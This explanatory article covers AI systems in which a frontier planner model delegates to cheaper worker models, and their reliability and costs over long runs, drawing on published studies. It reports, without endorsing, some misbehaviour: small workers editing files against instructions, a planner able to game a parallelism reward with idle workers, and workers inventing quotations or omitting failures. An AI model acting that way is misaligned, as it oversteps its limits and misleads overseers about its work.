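# Frontier AI models as planners for cheaper worker models: how delegation works and how reliable it is over long unattended runs

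## What does it mean for one AI model to plan and another to do the work?

Many AI systems of 2026 divide a job between several language models. One model, the planner, breaks a goal into pieces, assigns each piece to another model, called a worker, and evaluates the results. The planner is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive models available at the time. The workers are often cheaper models, in which case the group is a mixed team. Programmers use such teams to change large bodies of code, and AI companies now also sell them for research, spreadsheets and slides. A run can last a few minutes, or it can continue unattended for hours or days. It is still unclear how reliable the teams are over these longer runs.

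### The agent loop

A language model by itself can only take in and produce text; it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a model inside a loop that lets it do both. Ordinary software, called the harness, sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to use one of the tools. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives an answer instead of requesting a tool, or until the harness reaches a limit. *Advisor tool*, developer documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes a sample loop written in a short piece of Python with a cap of ten turns.

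*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a sequence of states, actions and observations. At step t, the system is in state sₜ, which includes everything it has read and done so far. It takes an action aₜ, gets back an observation oₜ, and moves to state sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). In the simplest harness, δ only appends the new text to the old.

Appending to the conversation in this way raises the cost, because providers charge for the tokens (words or parts of words) that a model reads as well as for those it writes. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 turns the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about five million. Prompt caching reduces the cost by giving a discount on text that the same model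 has already read in an earlier call. The discount covers only the unchanged beginning of the conversation, and it expires when the cache does, which at Anthropic is after either five minutes or one hour.

The conversation also has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at one time. Windows have become large. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen's holds up to a million tokens. A long job can still fill a large window, and quality may drop well before that point. OpenAI's *Subagents* calls it "context pollution" when logs and search results hide useful information, and "context rot" when performance declines as less relevant detail builds up.

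### One small task, a planner and two workers

Suppose a household asks an AI system which of two sixty-page broadband contracts will cost less over two years. A single agent would read both, and all 120 pages would stay in its context window for the rest of the job.

A planner with two workers reads the question and writes a brief for each worker, which is the written instruction for one piece of work. Each brief asks for the total cost of one contract over 24 months, including installation and price rises, with a page number for every figure. The harness starts two workers with fresh context windows and gives each its brief and its contract. The workers run their own loops for perhaps a dozen turns, searching, reading and adding up, and each returns a half-page report. The planner compares the reports, finds that one has no figure for price rises, and sends that worker back to look for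 it. Then it answers the household.

By the end, the planner has read a page or two of text but none of the contracts. If a worker missed a clause that raises the price every April, the planner receives a wrong total with a page number beside it, and nothing in its context window contradicts that total. To find the mistake, the planner would have to read the contract itself or have a worker read it again.

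Real products follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Claude Code, recommends a subagent (the company's word for a worker) when a side task would fill the main conversation with material that nobody will need again. The subagent "returns only the summary". OpenAI gives developers an example close to the broadband case. GPT-6 Astra gives each of two subagents the release notes for one software version, with instructions to use only those notes, then waits for both and combines the findings.

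Ruan and colleagues, at DeepWisdom and several universities, define a worker by four things the planner can set: instruction, context, tools and model. For the broadband worker, these would be the request for a 24-month total, the contract, a document reader with a calculator, and a cheap model. Their planner can only delegate or finish. Most commercial planners can also use tools to do some of the work themselves.

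### Two reasons to delegate

The obvious reason to split the work this way is to save money. Most turns in a long job are mechanical (open a file, run the tests, read the error), and a frontier model costs its full rate for those too. Moving them to a cheaper model saves money if that model gets them right and the planner's briefing and checking cost less than the move saves. Ruan and colleagues state the aim as maximising the expected value of 1{Success(G)} − λ·Cost(τ), where the first term is 1 if the run reaches the goal G and 0 otherwise, Cost(τ) is the cost of the run τ, and λ sets how much chance of success the user would give up for a saving.

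The other reason is the context window. A worker's window absorbs the clutter of its own task, and only the report reaches the planner.

Of these two reasons to delegate, only price calls for a weaker worker model. Separate windows help even when every worker runs on the planner's own model. Delegation does not save money by itself, since OpenAI warns that a run with subagents uses more tokens than a comparable run by a single agent. Much of what companies sell as multi-agent work is done by copies of the same model, and the success of such a team does not show how well cheaper workers would have handled the same briefs.

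Workers can also run in parallel, which saves time if the pieces do not depend on each other. In an interview for IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University said that N agents could at best finish N times as fast as one, provided the task splits into streams that can run simultaneously. That condition is hard to meet for most software.

### Four ways to share a job

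Expensive and cheap models can share work in several ways, and product names tend to blur them.

In the simplest arrangement, the planner writes a plan once and the worker executes it. Claude Code's opusplan setting works this way. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a session uses Opus, the more capable model, in plan mode and then switches to the cheaper Sonnet for execution. If a step in the plan rests on a wrong guess, Sonnet has to handle it without Opus unless somebody puts the session back into plan mode.

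A supervising planner stays for the whole job, reading reports, rejecting some of them, changing the plan and writing new briefs. The Orchestrator feature in Google's coding tool Antigravity comes close to this. Varun Mohan, who leads the product, explains in Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* that a model called Carbon plans, a faster one called Hydrogen writes code and runs tests, and Carbon steps back in when Hydrogen runs into trouble. A command called /swarm does this more fully, for jobs too big for one session. It coordinates parallel agents in separate workspaces so that their edits can't conflict, and adds other agents to run tests and challenge the changes. The user can assign design and checking to Carbon and routine edits to faster models.

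The advisor arrangement reverses the hierarchy. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model runs the task from beginning to end and consults Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Its request contains no text, because Anthropic's servers send the advisor the full transcript. The advisor writes its advice without using any tools, and the cheaper model carries on. This depends on the cheaper model requesting advice at the right moment, which it does not always do. Anthropic suggests a written reminder for Haiku, its smallest model, if it has not requested advice in its first turn.

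Finally, a router estimates the difficulty of a task at the outset and picks one model for all of it. A cascade tries the cheapest model first and moves up to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. Neither divides the task between models. Mohan objects to routers because difficulty changes during a long task as new dependencies emerge, which makes the first estimate outdated. He sells a rival product, but his point holds for any task long enough for unexpected problems to arise.

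The supervising planner matters most for long unattended runs because it does what a human manager would otherwise do while the work is going on. A router acts only before the work begins, a plan written once cannot respond to results, and an advisor helps only when the weaker model calls it. The supervising planner's mistakes also affect the most work. One bad brief can misdirect several workers, and if the planner accepts a false report, it bases the next brief on that report.

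### From HuggingGPT to Minions

The idea predates the products that use it. In *HuggingGPT* (2023), Shen, Song and colleagues used ChatGPT as a controller that split a request into tasks, chose a specialised model for each one from the descriptions on Hugging Face (a public library of models), and wrote up the results. The models it called were mostly tools for images, speech and text, with no agent loops of their own. In the same year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou described a cascade in *FrugalGPT*. A cheap model answers first, a small trained scorer rates the answer, and the question goes to a more expensive model only if the score is too low.

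Teams of agents also appeared in 2023, and most followed a fixed procedure. MetaGPT, for instance, gave its agents roles from a software firm, such as product manager and architect, and prescribed how they communicated. Ruan and colleagues criticize such systems as rigid because no predefined set of roles covers every task.

*Plan-and-Act* (2025), by Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, separated a planner from an executor for tasks on websites, mainly to improve the plans rather than to save money. They trained the planner on synthetic examples and had it revise the plan as the executor worked. The earlier system most like today's mixed teams is *Minions* (2025), by Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, in which a small model on the user's own computer read long documents for a frontier model in the cloud. At first the two models just chatted, but the small one struggled with multi-step instructions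 and long texts. The improved version already used much of what later became standard in writing briefs, with the frontier model writing many small jobs, each on a short chunk of a document, and combining the answers.

### What the products offer at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let one model plan and another do the work, but with Anthropic and OpenAI the workers mostly use the planner's model by default. In Claude Code, the user can set a model for each subagent, or Claude can choose one when it starts the subagent. If neither does, a custom subagent normally runs on the model of the conversation that started it. The built-in search worker is a partial exception, because for many customers it runs on Opus when the conversation uses the more capable Fable. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting for the default subagent model, and a subagent with no model of its own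 inherits the parent's. Codex can therefore run cheaper workers, though it may lack automatic switching between planning and execution; Xataka, a Spanish technology site, wrote in November that it has nothing like opusplan built in. Google goes furthest, because Orchestrator switches models without being told to. Google's *See what 6 builders are making with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* shows one user's animated moth, made with Carbon directing a swarm of Hydrogen workers. The companies' descriptions are of their own products, and each company sells both the planner and the workers.

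### What counts as long, and as unattended

A run is unattended if no person reviews or steers the work between the start and the end. Many long runs do not meet this definition. For example, the window Google provides for its swarms lets a user inspect and redirect any agent at any point.

Permission requests are an early problem in unattended runs because no one is there to answer them. If a Codex run has no way to show a new approval request, the action that needed approval fails and Codex returns the error to the parent agent. Claude Code sometimes has to ask whether it may charge the use of Fable to extra credits. In a background session, it waits five minutes by default and then ends the turn. For a run to last overnight, the user must therefore grant permissions in advance or rely on the planner to find another way when an action fails.

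A long run here is one that lasts at least several hours. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, as able to stay with complex projects "for hours". A buyer can learn little from the running time about how hard the work was. Mohan mentions test suites that take 45 minutes, so an agent that runs one eight times takes six hours, mostly waiting. OpenAI's *Subagents* also describes an experimental tool that starts one worker for every row of a spreadsheet, which could run overnight on thousands of easy, separate checks. On the other hand, a proof that takes a model twenty minutes might take a specialist a week. Researchers often measure difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, which can be much longer or shorter than the agent's running time.

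Reliability depends more directly on how many steps build on earlier ones. An error in row 40 of the spreadsheet affects only that row, but a wrong decision in the first hour of a software rewrite affects everything the workers have built on it by the ninth.

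## How does a planner direct its workers over many hours?

A supervising planner repeats a cycle, from dividing the goal to revising the plan, until the job ends. At each step, only some of the information in one context window is passed to another.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, demonstrates the whole cycle. The K2.5 model receives 24 hours of recorded computer game play, in 32 video files, and a user's request for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player goes up a level. K2.5 acts as both the planner and every worker.

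### One turn of the cycle

K2.5 first listed the folder, found 32 large files, and assigned one worker to each without opening any of the videos. Planners usually divide a job from an outline like this. In *The swarm that designs itself*, Bhabra describes an open-source harness from Doubleword, a company that sells access to models. The harness compresses a software repository into a short map, and the planner can open or search a few files before it divides the work. If the map leaves out a dependency between two folders, the planner may well give them to separate workers.

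K2.5 then wrote the briefs. The one for the first video gives the file's path, title and size, a guess that it lasts five to eight minutes, and the place to save the analysis. The worker receives neither the planner's reasoning nor the other 31 briefs.

Ruan and colleagues define a worker by four fields: the instruction and context, which determine what it knows, and the tools and model, which determine what it can do. Their planner fills in all four at every delegation, with a table of model prices in its prompt. It did not choose models especially well. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, Gemini 3 Flash as planner answered 80% correctly at $0.79 a question when every worker also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but 72% at $0.70 when it could pick from several worker models.

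Either the harness or the brief can restrict what workers do. Bhabra's harness limits workers to read-only tools, so they can't damage the repository. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes a harness, built at the University of Waterloo on top of Claude Code, that pairs a frontier model with a small local one. Its workers keep their file-editing tools, so writing "do not edit" in the brief doesn't prevent edits. In 9 of 50 runs on long programming tasks, workers on a two-billion-parameter model edited source files, even though the planner was instructed to make all code changes itself.

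The harness then starts each worker with a step limit. In Ruan and colleagues' system, the limit is 50 and the worker sees a countdown, because it loses its work if it runs out of steps before reporting. For their command-line tasks, each worker also gets a fresh container, an isolated copy of the machine, so it doesn't have the programs that the previous worker installed. The next brief therefore has to list the commands that worked, so the new worker can repeat them, and the ones that failed.

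K2.5's first worker extracted 82 frames, saved its analysis to a file, and returned a short message with the file's location. The planner later opened all 32 analyses. Gu and Lin's planner sees only the worker's final report, which their instruction limits to 150 words. The report usually omits failed attempts, uncertainties, and findings outside the brief. On search tasks, their harness notes whether each quotation appears word for word in the document the worker cites. This exposes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still support a wrong conclusion.

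The planner now has to accept the work or send it back. Ruan and colleagues instruct their planner to compare the worker's report with the original task. If the task mentions a keyboard interrupt, for example, the planner should check whether the worker tested one. A separate model also reads the worker's full record and lists what remains to be done. K2.5 was less strict with the videos. In its printed reasoning, it notes that all the analysis files exist and moves on to choosing clips for the page.

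Revising the plan was easy in that case. K2.5 started nine more workers to cut short clips, gave them the exact commands, and built the page. Ruan and colleagues' planner took ten rounds to answer a question about a museum exhibition, which asked how many figures in a set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. Gemini 3 Flash was both planner and worker. The first brief suggested catalogue numbers from the planner's memory, but those numbers belonged to unrelated drawings. The second warned against using them but described the figures as Tang dynasty ceramics, which the planner had corrected to Qing dynasty jade by the third. The fifth worker found that the snake's hands were inside its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the planner copied that finding into the next brief. By the seventh round, the planner's tentative answer was 11. It spent the remaining rounds checking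 the other animals and answered correctly, at a total cost of $3.06.

### What a good brief contains

Gu and Lin print the first brief that each of two frontier models wrote for the same worker model, Qwen3.8-27B. Both models had to get the worker to add options for loading modules to the interpreter for ABS, a small programming language.

GPT-6.1-Sol gave the worker instructions in four short sentences. The worker had to inspect the module loader, the cache, the tests and a few other things without editing anything, and identify the files and functions to change. It had to reply in at most 150 words, with paths and line numbers.

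Claude Opus 5.5 began by stating where the code was and what the program was. It then asked only narrow, factual questions: which function implements the `require` command, which directory it resolves file paths against, and whether there is a cache and, if so, what its variable is called and what type of key it uses. Opus allowed 200 words for the answer, although Gu and Lin's instruction had set a limit of 150.

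Sol's briefs on these tasks averaged about 45 words and Opus's about 130. More importantly, Sol left the much weaker worker to identify which files needed changing, while Opus asked the worker what the code did and made that decision itself. Narrow questions also make gaps in the worker's report easier to see. For example, if the planner asked about the cache and the report doesn't mention it, the worker skipped a question.

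Both planners solved at least as many tasks with workers as alone, and the two models differ in much besides the length of their briefs, so this comparison doesn't show that long briefs work better. Sol often gives workers small jobs while it edits and tests, and a short brief may be enough for those. Opus delegates mostly before its first edit, to learn about code it is about to change.

Ruan and colleagues tested the related question of how much of its own context a planner should pass on. They ran 50 GAIA questions three ways, with the same worker model, tools and system prompt. Workers got 86% right when they received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited the planner's full context, and 96% when the planner selected which context to pass on. The test is small, and selected context beat the bare instruction by only five questions, but the result fits what happened with the museum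 question. The sixth worker there needed to know about the snake's sleeves but not the other details of the five failed attempts.

In a good brief, the planner therefore states where the material is, what it has already confirmed, and which approaches have failed. It asks questions whose answers it can check, lists what the worker must leave alone, and specifies the form and length of the report. It can also explain how to interpret an awkward result. In a later brief, Opus asked the worker to check whether each failing test had also failed before the change, since the new code would not have caused those failures.

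### What planners do badly by default

Models do not reliably write such briefs unless taught to. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes the problems at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. A manager Devin can split a large job, start child Devins and coordinate them. Yan reports that managers trained on small delegations prescribe too much, which backfires when the manager doesn't know the code well. Managers also wrongly assume that the children share their knowledge, and the children don't pass discoveries back unprompted. Cognition worked on each problem separately and is still improving all of them. Yan's account is a practitioner's report without measurements, from a company that sells the product.

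A brief can over-prescribe some details and leave out others by assuming the worker already knows them. The first museum brief gave catalogue numbers that the planner had never looked up, and it would have been better without them. Opus's long brief for the ABS interpreter is safer because most of its detail is phrased as questions. If Opus was wrong to suspect that a cache existed, the worker could say so.

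Yan generally advises sharing as much context as possible between agents. This seems to conflict with the 84% that Ruan and colleagues' workers scored when they inherited everything, but the tasks are different. A GAIA question has one short answer, and the planner can often tell which earlier findings are relevant. A worker writing code makes dozens of small choices about style and edge cases, any of which can clash with a choice made elsewhere that the planner did not mention. I expect the best amount of context to be larger for coding, but nobody has run the three-way test on coding tasks.

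### Planners under planners

A single planner can read only a limited number of reports. If 1,000 workers each returned 300 tokens, the planner would have 300,000 tokens to read before it did anything else. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, avoids this by letting planners delegate to other planners. Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the result as a tree. The planner at the root splits the goal into large parts and gives each to another planner, which splits its part again, until the pieces are small enough for a worker. With ten branches at each of three levels, the tree reaches 1,000 workers and no planner reads more than ten reports. Planners do all the planning and leave all the coding to workers. In Cursor's mixed teams, the planners ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 and the workers on the cheaper Composer 2.5.

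Lin suspects that the tree works mainly because it keeps every context window small, and that running workers in parallel matters less. The token counts partly support this. The single agent in the earlier calculation read about five million tokens over 100 turns. Ten workers splitting those turns equally would read 55,000 tokens each, or 550,000 in total, not counting what the planner reads. That total is the same whether the workers run at once or one after another.

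Cursor did not test the claim separately, because its experiment compared an old and a new version of the harness that both ran many agents at once. The best evidence comes from Moonshot's tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions. A single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. A single agent whose harness discarded its history when the window overflowed scored 74.9%, and a planner with parallel workers scored 78.4%. Discarding the history therefore gained a single agent 14.3 of the 17.8 points that the planner and workers gained. Moonshot tested its own model and ran each configuration only once, but the result favours Lin's explanation, at least for accuracy.

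Bhabra also reports that Claude Opus, working alone, used 27.7 million tokens to audit about 7% of the code in a 512-file repository, and that 95% of those tokens were text it had already read. A team running entirely on Kimi K2.6 used 5.6 million tokens for its audit. Bhabra does not compare how many real faults the two approaches found, and Doubleword sells access to K2.6.

The goal is rewritten once more at every extra level in the tree. If each brief preserved 95% of the user's requirements, only about 86% would reach a worker three levels down. Cursor tries to limit this loss by having planners make the design decisions themselves and forbidding them to leave the same question to two branches.

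### How a run outlives a context window

Even a planner that reads only its workers' reports eventually fills its context window. One remedy is compaction, in which the planner summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The summary is written before it is clear which details will matter later, and any detail it omits is lost unless it is also stored elsewhere.

Many long runs therefore keep the project's state in files. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "thin control over thick state" in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, and built their AiScientist system around it. Its planner directs specialists that read a research paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. The specialists can start helpers, but those helpers can't start their own. The planner and all its workers run on the same model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GLM-5, so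 AiScientist doesn't pair a stronger planner with cheaper workers.

At step t, the planner sends specialist j a short directive dₜ and a map mₜ of the files in the shared workspace Wₜ. The specialist opens the files it needs, does its work and produces two things:

(sₜ, ΔWₜ) = πⱼ(dₜ, mₜ; Wₜ)

The specialist returns the summary sₜ to the planner and leaves its changes ΔWₜ in the workspace, where later specialists can find them. Each step therefore adds only a directive and a summary to the planner's context window, however much work the specialist did.

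AiScientist treats its files in three ways. Agents can add to logs of code changes and experiments but cannot overwrite them. Plans and analyses have a current version, with older ones still available. Short-lived control information has no history. A specialist that starts in the twentieth hour can read what its predecessors tried, what they assumed and where they got stuck, so work can restart from saved state without the earlier specialist's conversation.

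In one 23-hour run without human intervention, AiScientist completed 74 rounds of experiments on a task to detect insults in text. Its score on the validation data, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.903 to 0.982 over 18 improvements. To measure the files' contribution, Chen and colleagues removed the file system and reran the benchmarks with GLM-5. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research from scratch, the average score fell 6.41 points, from 33.73 to 27.32. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of tasks that earned a medal fell by 31.82 percentage points. Nearly all the runs without the files still produced a valid entry, so the loss came mostly in the later rounds of improvement, where the specialists had less to build on and probably repeated work. The builders tested their own system, but the drop in medals is too large to dismiss easily.

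Cursor's agents write design decisions into shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to its document. The agents also maintain a folder called the Field Guide. The harness puts the guide's index into every agent's context at the start, and the agents decide what goes in it, subject only to a line limit. Lin reasons that a model's weights do not change during a run, so whatever surprised one agent would surprise the next and is worth recording. He calls the results promising but gives no figures.

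The Field Guide and AiScientist's map solve the same problem with different risks. In AiScientist, a specialist may fail to open the right file. Every Cursor agent sees the Field Guide's index, so a mistaken entry reaches all of them.

### Training a planner to delegate

Yan attributes some of Cognition's difficulties to models having rarely practised communicating with other agents during training. Moonshot trained K2.5 specifically for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the behaviour that earned a reward is strengthened.

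Moonshot trained only the planner. The workers were frozen copies from earlier stages of K2.5's training, and the planner treated their reports like the output of any other tool. Training both together would have made it hard to tell which model was responsible for a result, since a team can reach the right answer despite a bad worker, or the wrong one despite good workers. To save compute, Moonshot began with small workers and moved to larger ones later.

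The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final answer. With r_perf alone, the planner tended to end up doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for starting workers. Because the planner could exploit this by starting many workers with nothing useful to do, r_finish rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the answer.

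Moonshot also limited the planner by what it calls critical steps, which count only the slowest worker in each parallel group:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Suppose the planner takes one step to start three workers, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps. The total is 101 steps, but the critical steps are 51, the planner's one plus the longest worker's 50. Splitting the longest piece into two of 25 reduces the critical steps to 31, while adding workers for trivial pieces does not reduce them. The planner therefore has a reason to divide the work evenly. The training tasks included no instruction to work in parallel, but many were too large for one agent to finish within its limits.

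With K2.5 as both planner and worker, the trained team beat a single K2.5 agent by 6.3 points on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, and reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. On Moonshot's own test, designed to suit parallel work, the team scored 58.3 and the single agent 41.6. Neither comparison includes an untrained planner with the same workers, so they do not show how much of the gain came from training rather than from using a team. Kimi's launch announcement gives a maximum of 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps.

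Ruan and colleagues did make that comparison, on a smaller scale. They reversed the usual mixed team by using Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the planner and Gemini 3 Flash for the workers. This team answered 57% of the GAIA questions. After they trained the planner on about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash doing the planning, the team answered 68%, compared with 80% when Gemini 3 Flash was the planner. The trained planner also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts rather than from better briefs.

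## How much does delegation save, and where does the money go?

Published savings from mixed teams range from nothing to almost 90%, and some teams have cost more than a frontier model working alone. Much of the difference comes from how much text the frontier model would otherwise have read.

### What a hundred steps cost

An agent re-reads its whole conversation at every step. If each step adds a tokens, the agent reads a·n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, so a run twice as long requires about four times as much reading.

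In a hypothetical run, an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 300. Gu and Lin's Delegent study prices GPT-6.1-Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. At those prices, the 200,000 tokens of new text cost $0.40 as input, and the 30,000 that the model writes cost another $0.30 as output. Re-reading earlier text adds 9.9 million tokens of cached input, which cost $0.99. The total is $1.69, and without the caching discount it would be $20.50.

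Suppose a planner takes only 30 of those steps and workers take the other 70. The planner's steps then cost about $0.30, or 18% of the original bill. That is less than 30% because the planner's conversation never gets long.

The workers add to this cost. If two workers take 35 steps each on the same frontier model, they cost $0.73 and the total is $1.03. If they run on Qwen3.8-27B instead, they cost about $0.04 at the rates Gu and Lin quote from the hosting company Chutes, and the total is $0.34. In this example, shorter conversations save $0.66 and cheaper workers save another $0.69. Real teams also need extra steps for briefing, checking and repairs, which the example leaves out.

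Agents read more than they write in real runs too. Slides from UT Austin describe an experiment in which 16 agents, all running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler over two weeks. The agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of less than $20,000.

### What Delegent saved

Gu and Lin compared a mixed team of models with the team's planner, GPT-6.1-Sol, working alone in the same harness on 175 programming tasks. In the team, GPT-6.1-Sol planned and made the code changes, while workers searched the code and ran tests. The workers used either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Gu and Lin did not develop any of these models.

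The table gives the results with Qwen workers. Costs are averages per task, and the last column adds the workers at the Chutes price.

| Task set | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with workers | Cost of Sol alone | Planner's cost with workers | Total with paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 short tasks) | 46 | 46 | $0.24 | $0.11 | $0.14 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | 63 | 63 | $0.62 | $0.23 | $0.27 |
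| DeepSWE (50 long tasks) | 29 | 29 | $2.11 | $0.70 | $0.81 |

The much smaller MiniCPM did about as well as Qwen in the worker role. The planner and MiniCPM together solved 30 DeepSWE tasks, and the planner cost $0.71 a task. The main difference was that MiniCPM needed more calls to do the same work, 106 per task compared with Qwen's 82. On their own, MiniCPM solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks and Qwen solved five, so neither could have replaced the planner.

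The saving grew with the length of the task, as expected from the arithmetic. Gu and Lin grouped the programming tasks by how many calls Sol made when working alone. Below 25 calls, the planner's cost with workers was typically about 60% of the solo cost, and 11% of the tasks became more expensive. Above 200 calls, it was typically about a quarter of the solo cost, and none of the tasks became more expensive.

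That trend may not hold for runs lasting days. The median DeepSWE task took only 25 minutes with Sol alone. Over many hours, a single agent has to compact its conversation, so the amount it reads grows less steeply and there is less for delegation to save.

Delegation also made the work slower. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with Qwen workers, and short SWE-bench Verified tasks took about twice as long as they did without delegation. The delay depends on the hardware that runs the workers. It matters little in overnight runs, but it would annoy a programmer waiting for a small fix.

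On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both with and without Qwen workers, but with them its own cost fell to 41% of what it was without them. The saving depended on how much Sol would have had to read without workers. When the documents were ordinary files, Sol could use a command that returns only the matching lines, and its cost fell to 63%. When a search engine returned whole documents, its cost fell to between a quarter and a third.

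The search figures leave out the cost of the workers because the logs did not record their token use. For anyone renting the worker model, that cost could exceed the savings. Delegation cut the planner's cost by only about five cents per question, and the workers made 194 calls per question. On the programming tasks, a worker call cost roughly a tenth of a cent at the Chutes price. At that rate, 194 calls would cost about 19 cents. Search calls were probably cheaper, since Qwen answered without reasoning first, but each would have to cost less than 0.03 cents for a renter to save anything. Someone who already owns the graphics card pays mainly for electricity.

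The matching scores leave room for a real difference between the two systems, especially on DeepSWE. Each system solved 29 of 50 tasks there, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 19 percentage points in either direction if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The margin is probably narrower because both systems tried the same tasks, but the team could still be ten points worse without this test detecting it. Pooling all 175 programming tasks, of which each system solved 138, reduces the margin to about nine points. The margin on the search result is only about two points, although those questions were easy for Sol.

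### How much came from the instruction

Sol was already delegating before Gu and Lin changed anything. In the comparison runs, it started subagents on 98% of DeepSWE tasks. These subagents also ran on Sol and accounted for 53% of its cost, so the $2.11 baseline already includes the cost of delegating to an expensive model.

Delegent moves the subagents to a cheap model and gives Sol a short instruction that explains the economics. Under this instruction, Sol should take as few steps of its own as possible, delegate investigation and testing but write the code itself, and stop keeping a task list. Sol had been making 23 calls per task to maintain that list and message its subagents, and it dropped nearly all of them. It also ran the tests once or twice per task instead of about eight times.

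Gu and Lin tested each change separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks. With the instruction and Sol workers, the cost fell to 60% and the team solved 34 tasks. With Qwen workers and no instruction, the planner's cost fell to 55% and the team solved 28. With both changes, it fell to 33%.

They credit about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the cheaper model, but the split depends on which change is counted first. The instruction accounts for 40 of the 67 percentage points saved if it is counted first, but only 22, or a third, if the cheaper model is. A team that keeps its expensive workers can still save a good deal just by telling the planner what its own steps cost.

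The instruction mattered most with the weakest workers. Without it, the team with 2B MiniCPM workers solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than Sol alone, at 51% of the planner cost. The instruction reserves programming for the planner, so without it Sol probably gave MiniCPM programming work it couldn't do. A user who checked only the bill would have missed the drop in solved tasks.

Delegation saved much less with Claude Opus 5.5 as planner, reducing its cost on DeepSWE only to 69% of the cost of working alone. Opus needed 18 steps per task alone, compared with 84 for Sol, and still took 13 with workers, so there was little expensive repetition to remove.

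### Cursor's SQLite bills

Cursor's cost figures come from much longer runs, in which teams of agents spent four hours or more rebuilding the SQLite database from its manual. Lin reports that the cheapest configuration, with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, cost $1,339. The most expensive, with GPT-5.5 in both roles, cost $10,565. All configurations eventually passed the whole test suite.

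Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the mixed team and $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 team. By subtraction, the planners cost $928 and $1,192. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most, so their price largely determined the total cost. In the mixed team, Opus produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost.

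A more expensive planner can also raise the cost of the workers. Fable 5 cost roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens as planner that planning cost slightly less. Its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's did, so the whole run cost substantially more. Lin doesn't explain why. Fable may have left more for the workers to figure out, or one of the two runs may have gone badly.

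The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing models, because the expensive team differed from the mixed one in its planner as well as its workers. Cursor also sells Composer 2.5 and sets its price. A more direct test would compare Opus 4.8 with and without cheap workers. Cursor did run Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but it graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. The bills show that using an expensive model for most of the work in a large team costs a lot, but not whether a single Opus agent would have produced as good a database for less.

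### The same two models, cheaper and dearer

In a comparison that keeps the same planner, Anthropic's developer team reported that Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Anthropic sells both models.

Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* gives the figures behind those percentages. The team answered 86.8% of the questions correctly at $18.53 each, while Fable alone answered 90.8% at $40.56. Delegation therefore raised the share of wrong answers by more than two fifths, from 9.2% to 13.2%. The saving may justify the extra errors in a market survey, but if someone has to find and correct each wrong answer, that work could use up the saving.

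The advantage disappeared on easier questions. Claude Fast also describes an experiment by Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, on a subset called BrowseComp200. These questions each needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading, compared with about 31 million on the full set. Delegating to Sonnet cost 60% more than using Fable alone and didn't improve the results. This was Martin's own test, not an official benchmark, and Claude Fast, which sells a kit for delegating work in Claude Code, is reporting it second-hand. Still, the result agrees with Gu and Lin's finding that delegation saves least on the shortest tasks.

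A fair comparison must also hold the amount of checking constant. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, describes a test in which Fable 5 coordinated Sonnet 5 workers as they looked up the entrance fee and reservation rules for ten American national parks. Fable had no web tools, so the workers did all the reading. The team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than Fable alone, and 84–98% of its input tokens were billed at Sonnet's rate.

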